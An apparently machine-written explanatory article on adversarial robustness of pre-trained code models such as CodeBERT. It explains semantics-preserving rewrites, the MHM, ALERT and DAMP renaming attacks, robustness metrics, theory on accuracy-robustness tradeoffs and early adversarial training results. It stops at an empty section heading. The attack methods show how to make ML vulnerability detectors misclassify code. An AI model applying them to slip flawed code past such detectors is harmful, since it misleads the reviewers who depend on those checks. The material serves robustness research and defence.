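# Accuracy and adversarial robustness in pre-trained code models, and whether adversarial training can improve both

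## What do accuracy and robustness mean for a code model, and how are they measured?

A pre-trained code model is a neural network trained first on a large body of source code and then on a specific task, such as spotting security flaws or finding the function that matches a programmer's query. These models do well on benchmark tests, but renaming a variable can change their answers even though it doesn't change what the program does. Accuracy is how often a model is right on ordinary programs, and robustness is how often it stays right when someone rewrites those programs without changing what they do. Training that improves robustness has often reduced accuracy, but since 2022 several groups have claimed methods that improve both.

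### The models and their tasks

Much of this research uses two models, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. Both are encoders, which turn a sequence of tokens (words, symbols and fragments of words) into a sequence of vectors. Each token starts as an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that the model looks up in a table. Twelve layers of computation then mix in information from the surrounding tokens, so the vector for `i` in a loop header differs from the vector for `i` elsewhere.

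*CodeBERT* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) trained a model with 125 million parameters on functions from public GitHub repositories in six programming languages. About 2.1 million of the functions were paired with documentation, and about 6.4 million were not. The model was pre-trained on two tasks, neither of which needs human labels. In the first, 15% of the tokens are hidden and the model predicts them. In the second, a simple generator fills hidden positions with plausible substitutes, and the model classifies each token as original or replaced. A model does better at both tasks if it has learned which names usually appear in which contexts.

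GraphCodeBERT has the same architecture, but its input also includes a graph of where each variable's value comes from. In `v = max_value - min_value`, the graph links `v` to the two variables on the right. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020) added the graph because programmers do not always follow naming conventions, so a variable's name alone is a poor guide to its meaning. They kept the hidden-token exercise and added two more. In one, the model restores missing links between variables, and in the other, it restores missing links between variables and the code.

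Fine-tuning then adapts the model to one task, using labelled examples. For a yes-or-no task, researchers add a small classifier that takes a vector representing the whole input, and train it together with the model. Five tasks recur in this literature.

| Task | Input | Output | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | one function | vulnerable or not | accuracy |
| Clone detection | two functions | same behaviour or not | F1 |
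| Code search | a query in English and a collection of functions | a ranking of the functions | mean reciprocal rank |
| Summarisation | one function | a comment in English | BLEU |
| Code question answering | a function and a question about it | an answer in English | BLEU, exact match and others |

F1 combines the share of predicted clones that are real with the share of real clones that the model detects. Mean reciprocal rank is the average, across searches, of one divided by the correct function's position in the results, so a correct function in second place scores one half. BLEU counts the word sequences that the generated text shares with a reference text.

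The tasks differ a lot in difficulty. On *CodeXGLUE*, a standard benchmark (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), CodeBERT reached an F1 of 96.5 for clone detection but only 62.08% accuracy for defect detection. The defect dataset, Devign, consists of 27,318 hand-labelled C functions from QEMU and FFmpeg. An older recurrent network without pre-training reached 59.37% accuracy on it. Much of the evidence on robustness comes from Devign, where even the best models misclassify about a third of the functions before any attack.

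### Rewrites that leave behaviour alone

Here is a short Java function that adds up an array of prices.

```java
int total(int[] prices) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < prices.length; i++) {
        sum += prices[i];
    }
    return sum;
}
```

Consistent renaming of two variables gives a version that a compiler treats no differently:

```java
int total(int[] buffer) {
    int node = 0;
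    for (int i = 0; i < buffer.length; i++) {
        node += buffer[i];
    }
    return node;
}
```

Dead code, here a variable that nothing ever uses, changes the text but not the result:

```java
int total(int[] prices) {
    int sum = 0;
    int retries = 3;
    for (int i = 0; i < prices.length; i++) {
        sum += prices[i];
    }
    return sum;
}
```

And a `while` loop can replace the `for` loop:

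```java
int total(int[] prices) {
    int sum = 0;
    int i = 0;
    while (i < prices.length) {
        sum += prices[i];
        i++;
    }
    return sum;
}
```

These are semantics-preserving transformations, provided the tool that applies them has no bugs. In *A Closer Look into Transformer-Based Code Intelligence Through Code Transformation*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2022) implemented about two dozen each for Java and Python, and found that renaming and the insertion or deletion of statements hurt performance most. In their opening example, the same model gave three different summaries for three equivalent forms of one Java method, including "create the table names for the given table" and "create the types of the types".

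In defect detection and clone detection, the correct answer stays the same, nearly by definition, when a program is rewritten without changing its behavior. Whether a function writes past the end of an array does not depend on the array's name, and two functions that behave alike still do after one has its variables renamed. A tester can therefore detect errors without knowing the correct answer, because if a model gives different answers for two equivalent programs, at least one is wrong. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 papers that test code models on this principle.

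For tasks that involve English, the case is a bit weaker. A function that matched a search query still matches it after renaming, but the names were part of the evidence for the match. When Lu and colleagues replaced function and variable names in Python code with placeholders such as `func` and `arg0`, removing much of that evidence, CodeBERT's search score fell from 0.869 to 0.507. In code question answering, the correct answer may contain a variable's name, so Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, renamed identifiers in the questions and answers as well as in the code.

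### How an attacker picks the rewrite

An adversarial example is a rewritten program chosen because the model gets it wrong. Trying rewrites at random will find some. But a function with five variables and a thousand candidate names for each has about 10¹⁵ renamings, too many to try them all, so attacks differ mainly in how they search.

An attacker with access to a model's internals can use gradients to find changes that mislead it. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) describes a method that represents a variable's name as a vector with a one in that name's slot and zeros elsewhere. The method holds the model's weights fixed, computes the gradient of the loss (a measure of the model's error) with respect to the vector, and uses it to choose a new name. It then tests the renamed program and repeats the process if the model's answer has not changed as desired.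 The model code2vec labelled one sorting function `sort` with 98.54% probability, but renaming `array` to `ttypes` changed the label to `contains` with 99.97% probability. Adding one unused variable called `upperhexdigits` produced the label `escape` with 100% probability.

This method does not carry over directly to CodeBERT because it needs one slot per variable name, and CodeBERT splits names into fragments. It also needs the model's weights, which an outside attacker usually doesn't have when the model runs on somebody else's server. The two attacks that matter most for what follows are therefore "black-box" attacks, which need only the model's predicted label and its confidence.

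*Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM), which treats the attack as a sampling problem. MHM repeatedly picks a local variable, draws a replacement from a large fixed list of names, and accepts or rejects the renaming with a probability that depends on the model's output. This last step distinguishes it from blind guessing. The review *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) reports MHM success rates of 46.4% and 54.7% against two older classifiers.

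However, MHM's replacement names can look absurd. In an example from *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022), MHM renames the variable `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, which a code reviewer would likely reject. ALERT, the attack the paper introduces, renames `buffer` to `queue` instead, and this also causes the model to make an error.

ALERT gets its candidate names from a pre-trained code model. It splits each name into fragments (`index2dict` becomes `index`, `2` and `dict`) and uses the model's hidden-token predictions to propose fragments that fit the context. It then ranks the resulting names by how close their vectors lie to those of the original and keeps the top 30 of 60. To decide which variable to rename first, it scores every occurrence of every variable by how much the model's confidence in the correct label drops when an "unknown"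 marker takes that occurrence's place:

$$IS_i = M(c)[y] - M(c^{*}_{-i})[y]$$

Here $c$ is the program, $y$ the correct label, $M(c)[y]$ the model's confidence in that label, and $c^{*}_{-i}$ the program with token $i$ blanked out. A variable's importance is the sum over all its occurrences, so a variable that appears often can have high importance even if each occurrence contributes little.

ALERT's greedy search takes variables in order of importance. For each variable, it tries all the candidate names and stops if one changes the model's prediction. Otherwise, it keeps the name that lowers the model's confidence most and moves to the next variable. This can miss the best combination of names, because the best single change may not be part of it. If the greedy search fails, ALERT runs a genetic search, which keeps a population of renaming plans, combines pairs of plans or changes one entry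 at random, and retains the plans that lower the model's confidence most. In a small user study, four programmers rated how natural the new names were in 100 code snippets, giving ALERT's names close to 4 out of 5 and the original MHM's about 2.

*An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) reports that renaming a single identifier is enough to change a model's output for many programs. In code summarisation, attacks on the method's name succeeded 88.81% of the time, compared with 27.12% for names in `throw` statements. The higher figure is weaker evidence of poor robustness than it looks, because a method's name is often already a summary of the code.

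### Four measures, and how they can disagree

Suppose a test set has $N$ programs, the model is right on $N^+$ of them before the attack, and the attack makes it wrong on $N^-$ of those. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{N^+}{N}, \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{N^-}{N^+}, \qquad \text{robust accuracy} = \frac{N^+ - N^-}{N}.$$

The performance drop is the score on the original test set minus the score after the rewrites. Asgari and colleagues urge researchers to standardise the names of their metrics and cite exact formulas. This is sound advice, because two models can rank in opposite orders depending on which of these quantities is used.

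For example, two models might be tested on the same 1,000 programs. Model A is right on 640, and the attack makes it wrong on 480 of those. Model B is right on 400, and the attack makes it wrong on 280 of those.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 64% | 40% |
| Attack success rate | 75% | 70% |
| Performance drop | 48 points | 28 points |
| Robust accuracy | 16% | 12% |

B has the lower attack success rate and the smaller drop, and yet under attack it is right on fewer programs than A. The success rate is a share of what the model got right to begin with, and B had less to lose. One line of algebra connects the quantities:

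$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

At 40% clean accuracy, B would need an attack success rate below 60% to overtake A. The extreme case is a clone detector that answers "yes" to every pair. No attack can change its answer, so the attack success rate and the drop in accuracy are both zero. On a test set with equal numbers of clones and non-clones, it is right half the time, whether or not it is attacked.

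Yang and colleagues published both clean accuracies and attack success rates, so the identity can be applied to real models. They count success only over correctly classified programs that have a local variable to rename, so the last column below gives a lower bound on robust accuracy against ALERT, not an exact value. One of their three tests was authorship attribution, the task of naming a program's author. In these results, MHM could choose only from ALERT's natural-looking names.

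| Task | Model | Clean accuracy | MHM success rate | ALERT success rate | Robust accuracy, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | CodeBERT | 63.76% | 35.66% | 53.62% | 29.6% |
| Defect detection | GraphCodeBERT | 63.65% | 55.17% | 76.95% | 14.7% |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 96.97% | 20.05% | 27.79% | 70.0% |
| Clone detection | GraphCodeBERT | 97.36% | 3.42% | 7.96% | 89.6% |
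| Authorship attribution | CodeBERT | 90.35% | 19.27% | 35.78% | 58.0% |
| Authorship attribution | GraphCodeBERT | 89.48% | 32.11% | 61.47% | 34.5% |

The two models have almost the same clean accuracy on every task, but their accuracy under attack differs widely. GraphCodeBERT held up much better on clone detection and much worse on the other two tasks, so its data-flow graph did not give the general protection against renaming that the argument for it might suggest. The table also shows that robust accuracy depends on the attack. A stronger search finds more failures in the same model, so results under MHM and ALERT are not comparable.

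Clean accuracies within each task are so close here that the attack success rate alone would have ranked the models correctly. It can mislead when researchers compare a model before and after a new kind of training, because the training may also change clean accuracy. If clean accuracy rises and the success rate falls, robust accuracy must have risen, but if both fall, researchers have to multiply clean accuracy by one minus the success rate to find out whether it did.

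MHM and ALERT depend on a classifier's confidence in a label, so they don't suit search and question answering, where the output is a ranking or a sentence that isn't simply right or wrong. For those tasks, Li, Wu and Zhao applied a set of transformations to the test programs without targeting any particular model, and reported how much performance dropped. This is a milder test than searching for each model's own weak points. As with models A and B, the score after the transformations matters more than the drop, because a model that starts with a low score can drop only slightly and still perform poorly.

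Li, Wu and Zhao also ask whether there is a simple way to improve performance and robustness together. In the terms above, this means using one training method to raise both clean accuracy and robust accuracy, on the same task and against the same attack. The leading candidate is adversarial training, which adjusts the model to minimise its error on the worst rewrites that a search can find.

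## Why can robustness cost accuracy, and when need it not?

Adversarial training could plausibly improve accuracy as well as robustness, because each rewritten program is an extra training example with a correct label, and the search picks the rewrites on which the model performs worst. In image classification, where most of the theory comes from, it has raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers against small changes to the pixels. On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, the mildest version of this training raised clean accuracy from 99.31% to 99.36% and robust accuracy from 29.45% to 95.05%. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs, training against changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range raised robust accuracy from zero to 41.93% but cut clean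 accuracy from 92.20% to 79.57%. Mixing ordinary photographs into the training recovered about five points of clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by about four.

### A case where the two must conflict

Tsipras and colleagues explain the loss with an artificial dataset that is simple enough to analyse exactly. Each example has a label $y$, equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, one reliable feature $x_1$, and $d$ weak features:

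$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred slightly to the label's side of zero. With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, each one matches the label's sign only 51.2% of the time, but their average matches it 99.9% of the time because the noise cancels out. If $p$ is 0.95, training only for clean accuracy will favour the weak features over the reliable one.

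Now let an attacker change every feature by up to $2\eta$, which here is 0.06. This is small compared with the noise, but it moves the centre of each weak feature's bell curve from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so the weak features look as if they came from the opposite label. Their average now has the right sign only about 0.1% of the time. The reliable feature keeps its sign, because a change of 0.06 cannot make $+1$ negative.

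The theorem covers every possible classifier on this dataset. If clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$, the bound on robust accuracy is $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is 95%, and a classifier that uses only the reliable feature reaches it.

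The proof rests on the examples where the reliable feature and the weak features point to different labels. In clean data these conflicts make up a share $1-p$ of examples, and the weak features are on the correct side. Under attack they make up a share $p$, and the reliable feature is on the correct side. The classifier cannot tell an attacked conflict from a clean one, so it has to treat them alike. Suppose it sides with the reliable feature in a share $q$ of conflicts and errs in a share $r$ of the other cases. Then

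$$\delta = (1-p)\,q + p\,r, \qquad \text{accuracy under attack} = p\,q + (1-p)\,r,$$

and since $p$ is at least one half, the accuracy under attack cannot exceed $\frac{p}{1-p}$ times $\delta$. With $p = 0.95$, conflicts are 19 times as common under attack as in clean data.

The result requires a reliable feature that is sometimes wrong and an attacker strong enough to reverse the weak features. More training data would not remove the tradeoff, because the bound applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution.

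### The same conflict in code

A version for code needs only two clues, a function's structure and its names. Suppose that half of all functions are vulnerable. The structure, meaning everything that renaming leaves unchanged, indicates the correct label 70% of the time. The names indicate it 90% of the time, and errors in the two clues are independent. The attacker can choose any names but cannot change the structure.

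| Rule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the names | 90% | 0% |
| Follow the names if the structure suggests "vulnerable", otherwise answer "safe" | 80% | 35% |
| Follow the structure | 70% | 70% |

The middle rule uses names for half of the functions, where it is right 90% of the time on clean programs and always wrong under attack. On the other half, it is right 70% of the time in both conditions. No fixed rule beats any of these three on both measures. For each reading of the structure, if a rule's answer depends on the names, the attacker can always force an error. If it doesn't, the rule can be right at most 70% of the time.

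Now suppose that structure points to the correct label 95% of the time, while names stay at 90%. The most accurate rule is to follow structure, which gives 95% clean and robust accuracy. But ordinary training may still produce a model that relies on names, perhaps because they are easier to learn from. CodeBERT's pre-training, for example, already trains it to predict them. A model that follows names has 90% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. If robust training makes it follow structure instead, both figures rise to 95%.

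The two cases differ in which clue to trust when the clues disagree. When structure is right for 70% of functions, names are right and structure wrong for 27%, while structure is right and names wrong for only 7%, so ignoring names discards useful evidence. When structure is right for 95%, those figures become 4.5% and 9.5%, so names should never change the answer.

Robustness need not reduce accuracy when the most accurate rule already ignores everything the attacker can change. For adversarial training to improve both accuracy and robustness, the normally trained model must also fall short of that rule, and this training must bring it closer.

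How much accuracy a model loses by ignoring names depends on how much it can learn from structure. An expert might find every vulnerability from structure alone, but a model that is 80% accurate using structure and 90% accurate using names will lose ten points by giving up names. This is one way early defences for code models could lose clean accuracy, even on tasks where names are irrelevant in principle. Separately, fine-tuning can lower accuracy by damaging what a model learned in pre-training.

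### When names are part of the answer

In defect detection and clone detection, a program's behaviour determines the correct answer, so a model that fully understood the code's structure would not need identifier names. This is only partly true of defect detection on Devign, because the model sees one function at a time. Whether an unchecked length is dangerous can depend on what the function's callers have already checked, so a name such as `validated_len` might carry information that appears nowhere else in the input.

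Summarisation, code search and method naming (predicting a function's name from its body) can depend on the names in the code as well as on what it does. A good summary of the `total` function shown earlier is "adds up the prices". If `prices` is renamed `buffer`, nothing in the function shows that it deals with prices. Two functions with identical behaviour can need different summaries, so a model cannot recover the lost information by getting better at reading structure. This is one reason CodeBERT's search score fell so far when placeholders replaced the names, although the placeholders' unfamiliarity may explain some of the fall. Authorship attribution is a more extreme case, because programs by two programmers can do exactly the same thing and differ only in style.

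For these tasks, how much accuracy a model loses by being robust depends on which names the attacker may use. If the attacker can change `prices` to any word, a robust model has to ignore the name, but if the only options are `costs` and `amounts`, it can still use the name as evidence that the function deals with money. Similarly, the theorem's bound no longer applies if the attacker cannot shift the weak features far enough to reverse them.

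### Whether an accurate and robust model exists

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong before any attack. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that a permitted change, which for code means rewriting the program, can push across its decision boundary. In the ALERT results for CodeBERT on defect detection, the natural error was 36.2% and the boundary error was at most 34.2%. In the example where structure predicts the label 70% of the time and names predict it 90% of the time, a model that follows names has a natural error of 10% and a boundary error of 90%.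 A model that follows structure has a natural error of 30% and no boundary error.

This equation does not require one part to rise when the other falls. Zhang and colleagues give a separate example in which that tradeoff does occur. Points lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates every $\epsilon$, the distance by which an attacker may move a point. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but an attacker can make it wrong on every point. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. Their training method, TRADES, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for any change in the model's output when the input changes slightly. The weight on this penalty sets the balance between accuracy and robustness, and in this example its two extremes give the perfect classifier and the constant one.

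The example works because inputs with opposite labels are close enough for the attacker to change one into the other. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found that this is rare in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels differed by 0.212 at the pixel where they differed most, while attacks in standard experiments change each pixel by at most 0.031. Images with different labels in the other three datasets were also further apart than standard attacks can reach, except for a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

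Yang and colleagues then prove that if different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to any change of size $r$. An input starts at distance zero from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. A change of size $r$ leaves it at most $r$ from its own class and at least $r$ from the others, so it is never closer to a wrong class. The artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't meet this condition because its bell curves overlap and its reliable feature is sometimes wrong. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic.

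The argument carries over to code when behaviour determines the label. No series of behaviour-preserving rewrites can then turn a vulnerable function into a safe one, so the classes stay separate and an accurate and robust classifier exists. But its existence doesn't guarantee that training can find it. The classifier in the proof measures the distance to every possible member of each class. A version for code would have to recognise when two programs behave alike, which no algorithm can do for all programs.

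The conclusion also depends on which changes the attacker can make. The conditions `i < n` and `i <= n` differ by one token, and the second can make a loop write past the end of an array. Renaming cannot turn one into the other, but a method that perturbs the embeddings of all tokens might. If it did, the model would be trained to predict the old label when the correct label had changed.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, count an input as adversarial only if its original label is still the most likely one given the data distribution. They object that the theorem's attack on the artificial dataset makes the opposite label more likely, so by their definition the attacker has changed the true answer.

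For code, how strong this objection is depends on the task. Suppose a vulnerable function in the 70% and 90% example has a structure that suggests "vulnerable", and an attack gives it names typical of safe functions. About 79% of ordinary functions with this combination are safe, so by the definition of Stutz and colleagues the correct label is now "safe", even though the function can still write past the end of its array. The objection therefore fails in tasks where behaviour determines the label, and there the theorem describes a real problem for any model that needs names to reach its best accuracy. The objection is stronger in summarisation, because renaming can change which summary is best.

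### Why training may still miss it

Training on limited data may not find an accurate and robust model even when one exists. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding correctly labelled examples can increase a linear model's error on ordinary inputs when training selects the smallest weights that fit the data.

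In a numerical version of their simplest case, the correct output is a weighted sum of three features, and the true weights of the first two are 1 and 0. The only training example contains just the third feature, so the model learns that weight correctly and sets the others to 0. We then add an example in which the first two features both equal 1 and the third is 0. Its correct output is 1, and the smallest weights that produce this are ½ and ½. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is now wrong. If the variance of the first feature is 1 and that of the second is 10, the average squared error on ordinary inputs rises from 1 to 2.75.

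Something similar could happen in code. Transforming a program adds several features at once, such as an unfamiliar name and an unused variable. A few labelled examples are not enough to determine which of these features matter for the label, so the model may give some weight to the wrong ones. If this explanation is right, the accuracy loss should shrink as the training set grows, because more data would distinguish the relevant features from the irrelevant ones.

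Raghunathan and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10, but Tsipras and colleagues found nearly the opposite on MNIST, where adversarial training raised clean accuracy when examples were few and lowered it when they were plentiful. Both results can be right because the datasets and the permitted changes differed, but the size of the training set alone doesn't predict the loss of accuracy. Devign is small, and models do poorly on it even before any attack, so a shortage of data is a plausible cause of accuracy losses there. Researchers could test this by training on increasingly large parts of the dataset and measuring the loss of accuracy at each size.

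Other image experiments also suggest that the difficulty lies in generalising from the training data. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a network tested by Yang and colleagues correctly classified 99.84% of clean training images but only 83.51% of clean test images. Under attack, its accuracy was about 93% on training images and 43.51% on test images. They also tested dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, dropout raised one TRADES model's clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Ordinary training with dropout still gave higher clean accuracy, at 96.66%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise attributes the problem to the difficulty of learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

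Unlabelled data can make up for some of the shortage. In robust self-training, researchers train an ordinary model, use it to label a large set of unlabelled examples, and then train a robust model on all the data. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that for linear regression without noise, this never increases the error on ordinary inputs. They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images, once against small pixel changes and once against rotations and shifts.

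| Permitted change | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Small pixel changes | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Small pixel changes | Adversarial with self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Rotations and shifts | Ordinary | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| Rotations and shifts | Worst of ten random changes | 95.0% | 73.9% |
| Rotations and shifts | Worst of ten, with self-training | 95.8% | 75.1% |

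When the attack changed pixels, self-training improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training, but clean accuracy was still 3.4 points below the ordinary model's. When the attack rotated or shifted images, robust training matched or slightly exceeded ordinary training on clean images, even without the extra unlabelled data. Self-training is a natural candidate for code models because unlabelled code is plentiful. On Devign, though, the ordinary model would mislabel about a third of the new functions, whereas the proof assumes noiseless labels.

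Stutz and colleagues suggest why robustness to rotations might reduce accuracy less than robustness to pixel changes. They distinguish attacks that stay within the set of realistic inputs (the data manifold) from attacks that leave it. To know this set exactly, they built a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random rotations, shifts and changes of scale. Ordinary pixel attacks left the set of realistic images. Attacks confined to realistic images succeeded less often as the researchers added training data, and test error fell too. They conclude that adversarial examples of this second kind are generalisation errors, mistakes that a large enough test set would also reveal.

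Training on worst-case realistic images raised clean accuracy, especially when training images were few. On two standard image datasets, training on worst-case rotations, shifts and similar changes was clearly better than applying them at random. However, training against pixel attacks needed about 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the clean accuracy of ordinary training. The network had to learn both the task and how to resist noise patterns that never appear in ordinary images.

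ALERT's renamings produce programs that someone might write. The original MHM's renamings are much less plausible, and a perturbed embedding may not correspond to any program. If Stutz and colleagues are right, training on natural renamings should help clean accuracy more than training on MHM's renamings or perturbed embeddings. The gain could still be small, because correcting a mistake raises clean accuracy only if the test set contains similar programs, and many realistic renamings are rare.

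### The debate in 2026

The theorem and the existence proof are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data. In practice, adversarial training of image classifiers still often lowers clean accuracy. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trace part of this drop to images that the model barely classifies correctly, where an attack with about a tenth of the usual strength succeeds. Changing the strength of the attack on these images during training affected clean accuracy but barely affected the model's final robustness. Weakening the attack on the remaining images made the model much less robust.

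Their method therefore uses a weaker, fixed attack on the borderline images. It also creates two altered versions of each image, attacks both, and blends the results. Training then moves the model's output for the blended image closer to its outputs for the two unattacked versions, blended in the same proportions. Wang and colleagues report that, on three image datasets, the method balances accuracy and robustness better than four common forms of adversarial training and 14 related methods.

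*The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues that stable classifiers need more parameters than fitting the training data would require (overparameterisation). If this holds for code, a model might be too small to be both accurate and robust, even with an ideal training method.

Wang and colleagues claim to reconcile accuracy and robustness, but only relative to other robust training methods. This is easier than improving on ordinary training, as the CIFAR-10 results for self-training against pixel changes show. To count as improving both, a code model must be more accurate and more robust than the same model after ordinary fine-tuning.

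## How was adversarial training first applied to programs, and what did it cost?

In 2019 and 2020, three research groups trained code models on programs rewritten to be difficult for them. The models learned each task from scratch, without pre-training like CodeBERT's. The groups had to find these rewrites fast enough to use in training and keep the models accurate on ordinary code.

### The training objective

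Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower its average loss on the training programs. Adversarial training does the same, but it replaces each program with the permitted rewrite that gives the highest loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in T(x)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a training program, $y$ is its correct label, and $T(x)$ is the set of programs that the permitted rewrites can produce from $x$, including $x$ itself. The model $f_\theta$ has weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the loss. The inner maximisation picks the program $x'$ in $T(x)$ with the highest loss. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this loss over programs and labels drawn from the data $D$, and training adjusts $\theta$ to minimise that average. The label stays the same throughout, so the objective only makes sense if no rewrite changes the correct answer.

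Suppose a vulnerable function has three permitted versions, and the model gives the label "vulnerable" a probability of 82% on the original, 61% on the second version and 10% on the third. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so the losses are about 0.2, 0.5 and 2.3. Ordinary training uses the original's loss of 0.2, while data augmentation with a randomly chosen version gives a loss of 1.0 on average. Adversarial training uses the highest loss, 2.3, so this function influences the weights much more. After the update, a different version may have the highest loss, so the search for the worst version has to be repeated.

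### Why the search is hard for programs

An attacker can target an image classifier by changing pixels in small steps, each in a direction that raises the loss. Variable names are discrete, so they can't be changed this way. The attacker can compute how the loss would change if the vector for `prices` moved slightly, but the vectors for other real names may all be too far away for that estimate to hold.

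Trying every option is not practical either. The short `total` function shown earlier has three names to change: `prices`, `sum` and `i`. With a vocabulary of 10,000 names and no name used twice, the number of renamings is

$$10{,}000 \times 9{,}999 \times 9{,}998 \approx 10^{12}.$$

At 1,000 versions a second, a computer would need about 32 years to find the worst version of one small function for one setting of the weights. Choosing the worst name for each variable separately takes only about 30,000 tests but, like ALERT's greedy search, can miss the worst combination.

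Each candidate must also be a valid program with the same behaviour. Renaming `sum` to `i`, for example, would give two variables the same name. Inserting or reordering statements takes more care and more time. In *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (Bielik and Vechev, 2020), renaming variables throughout the training set took 0.1 seconds, because it only meant replacing entries in the arrays that the network reads. Structural changes took 7 seconds, because the software had to turn the arrays back into programs, edit them and convert them to arrays again.

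All three groups therefore settled for a bad rewrite instead of the worst one.

### Renaming by gradient

Yefet and colleagues call their gradient-guided renaming attack DAMP. It uses a single gradient calculation to estimate the effect of every possible new name. Against code2vec, a network that predicts a Java method's name from its body, DAMP kept the two most promising names, tested them, and repeated the step once from each. It renamed only one variable per program. After the attack, code2vec still correctly named 6% of the methods it had originally got right, compared with 34% after the same number of trials with random names.

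Yefet and colleagues then compared several defences. For adversarial training, they added the loss on a renamed version of each method to the loss on the original, using a single step of DAMP to choose the new name. This made training about three times slower. Adversarial fine-tuning took a finished model and trained it for one pass on renamed methods only. Outlier detection required no retraining. It found the variable whose vector was furthest from the average of the other names in the method, and replaced its name with an "unknown" marker if the distance exceeded a threshold. The simplest defences hid every variable name, either only at test time or during training as well.

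In the results below, robustness is one minus the success rate of DAMP's renaming attack. The last column multiplies robustness by the clean score to approximate performance under attack. This approximation is rough because F1 is not the same as accuracy.

| Defence | Clean F1 | Robustness to renaming | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.0% | 6 |
| Names hidden at test time only | 80.0 | 100% | 80 |
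| Names hidden in training and testing | 90.4 | 100% | 90 |
| Outlier detection | 97.9 | 74.4% | 73 |
| Adversarial training | 95.0 | 68.8% | 65 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.1 | 13.6% | 12 |
| Vocabulary cut to 10,000 names | 92.7 | 6.6% | 6 |

The product of accuracy and robustness is highest for a model that never sees variable names, although Yefet and colleagues call outlier detection and adversarial training the "sweet spots" between the two. That model's clean F1 is 4.6 points lower than with adversarial training, but it scores about 25 points higher under attack, so adversarial training is the better choice only if attacks are fairly rare. The result for outlier detection is also somewhat inflated, because the attacker could see code2vec but not the defence in front of it. An attacker who knew about the filter could look for harmful names that stay under the threshold.

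The undefended model has a perfect score because Yefet and colleagues measured F1 only on methods that this model had named correctly, so no defence could score higher. Suppose the original model is right on 500 of 1,000 methods, and a defended model is right on 475 of those and 40 of the others. Accuracy on all 1,000 methods rises from 50% to 51.5%, but accuracy on the chosen subset falls from 100% to 95%.

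Retraining can lower this score even without a defence. When Yefet and colleagues retrained code2vec without one, it scored 99.0 with a vocabulary of 100,000 names and 98.0 with 50,000. The smaller vocabularies may explain some of this, but two models trained separately will also make different mistakes, and this test counts only mistakes the original model didn't make. So the five-point loss from adversarial training is probably an overestimate, and there may have been no loss on the full test set.

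Adversarial fine-tuning was worse on both measures, which surprised Yefet and colleagues. Unlike adversarial training, it stopped training the model on unmodified methods and allowed only one pass over the data to learn from the renamed ones, which could explain the result.

### Program sketches with holes

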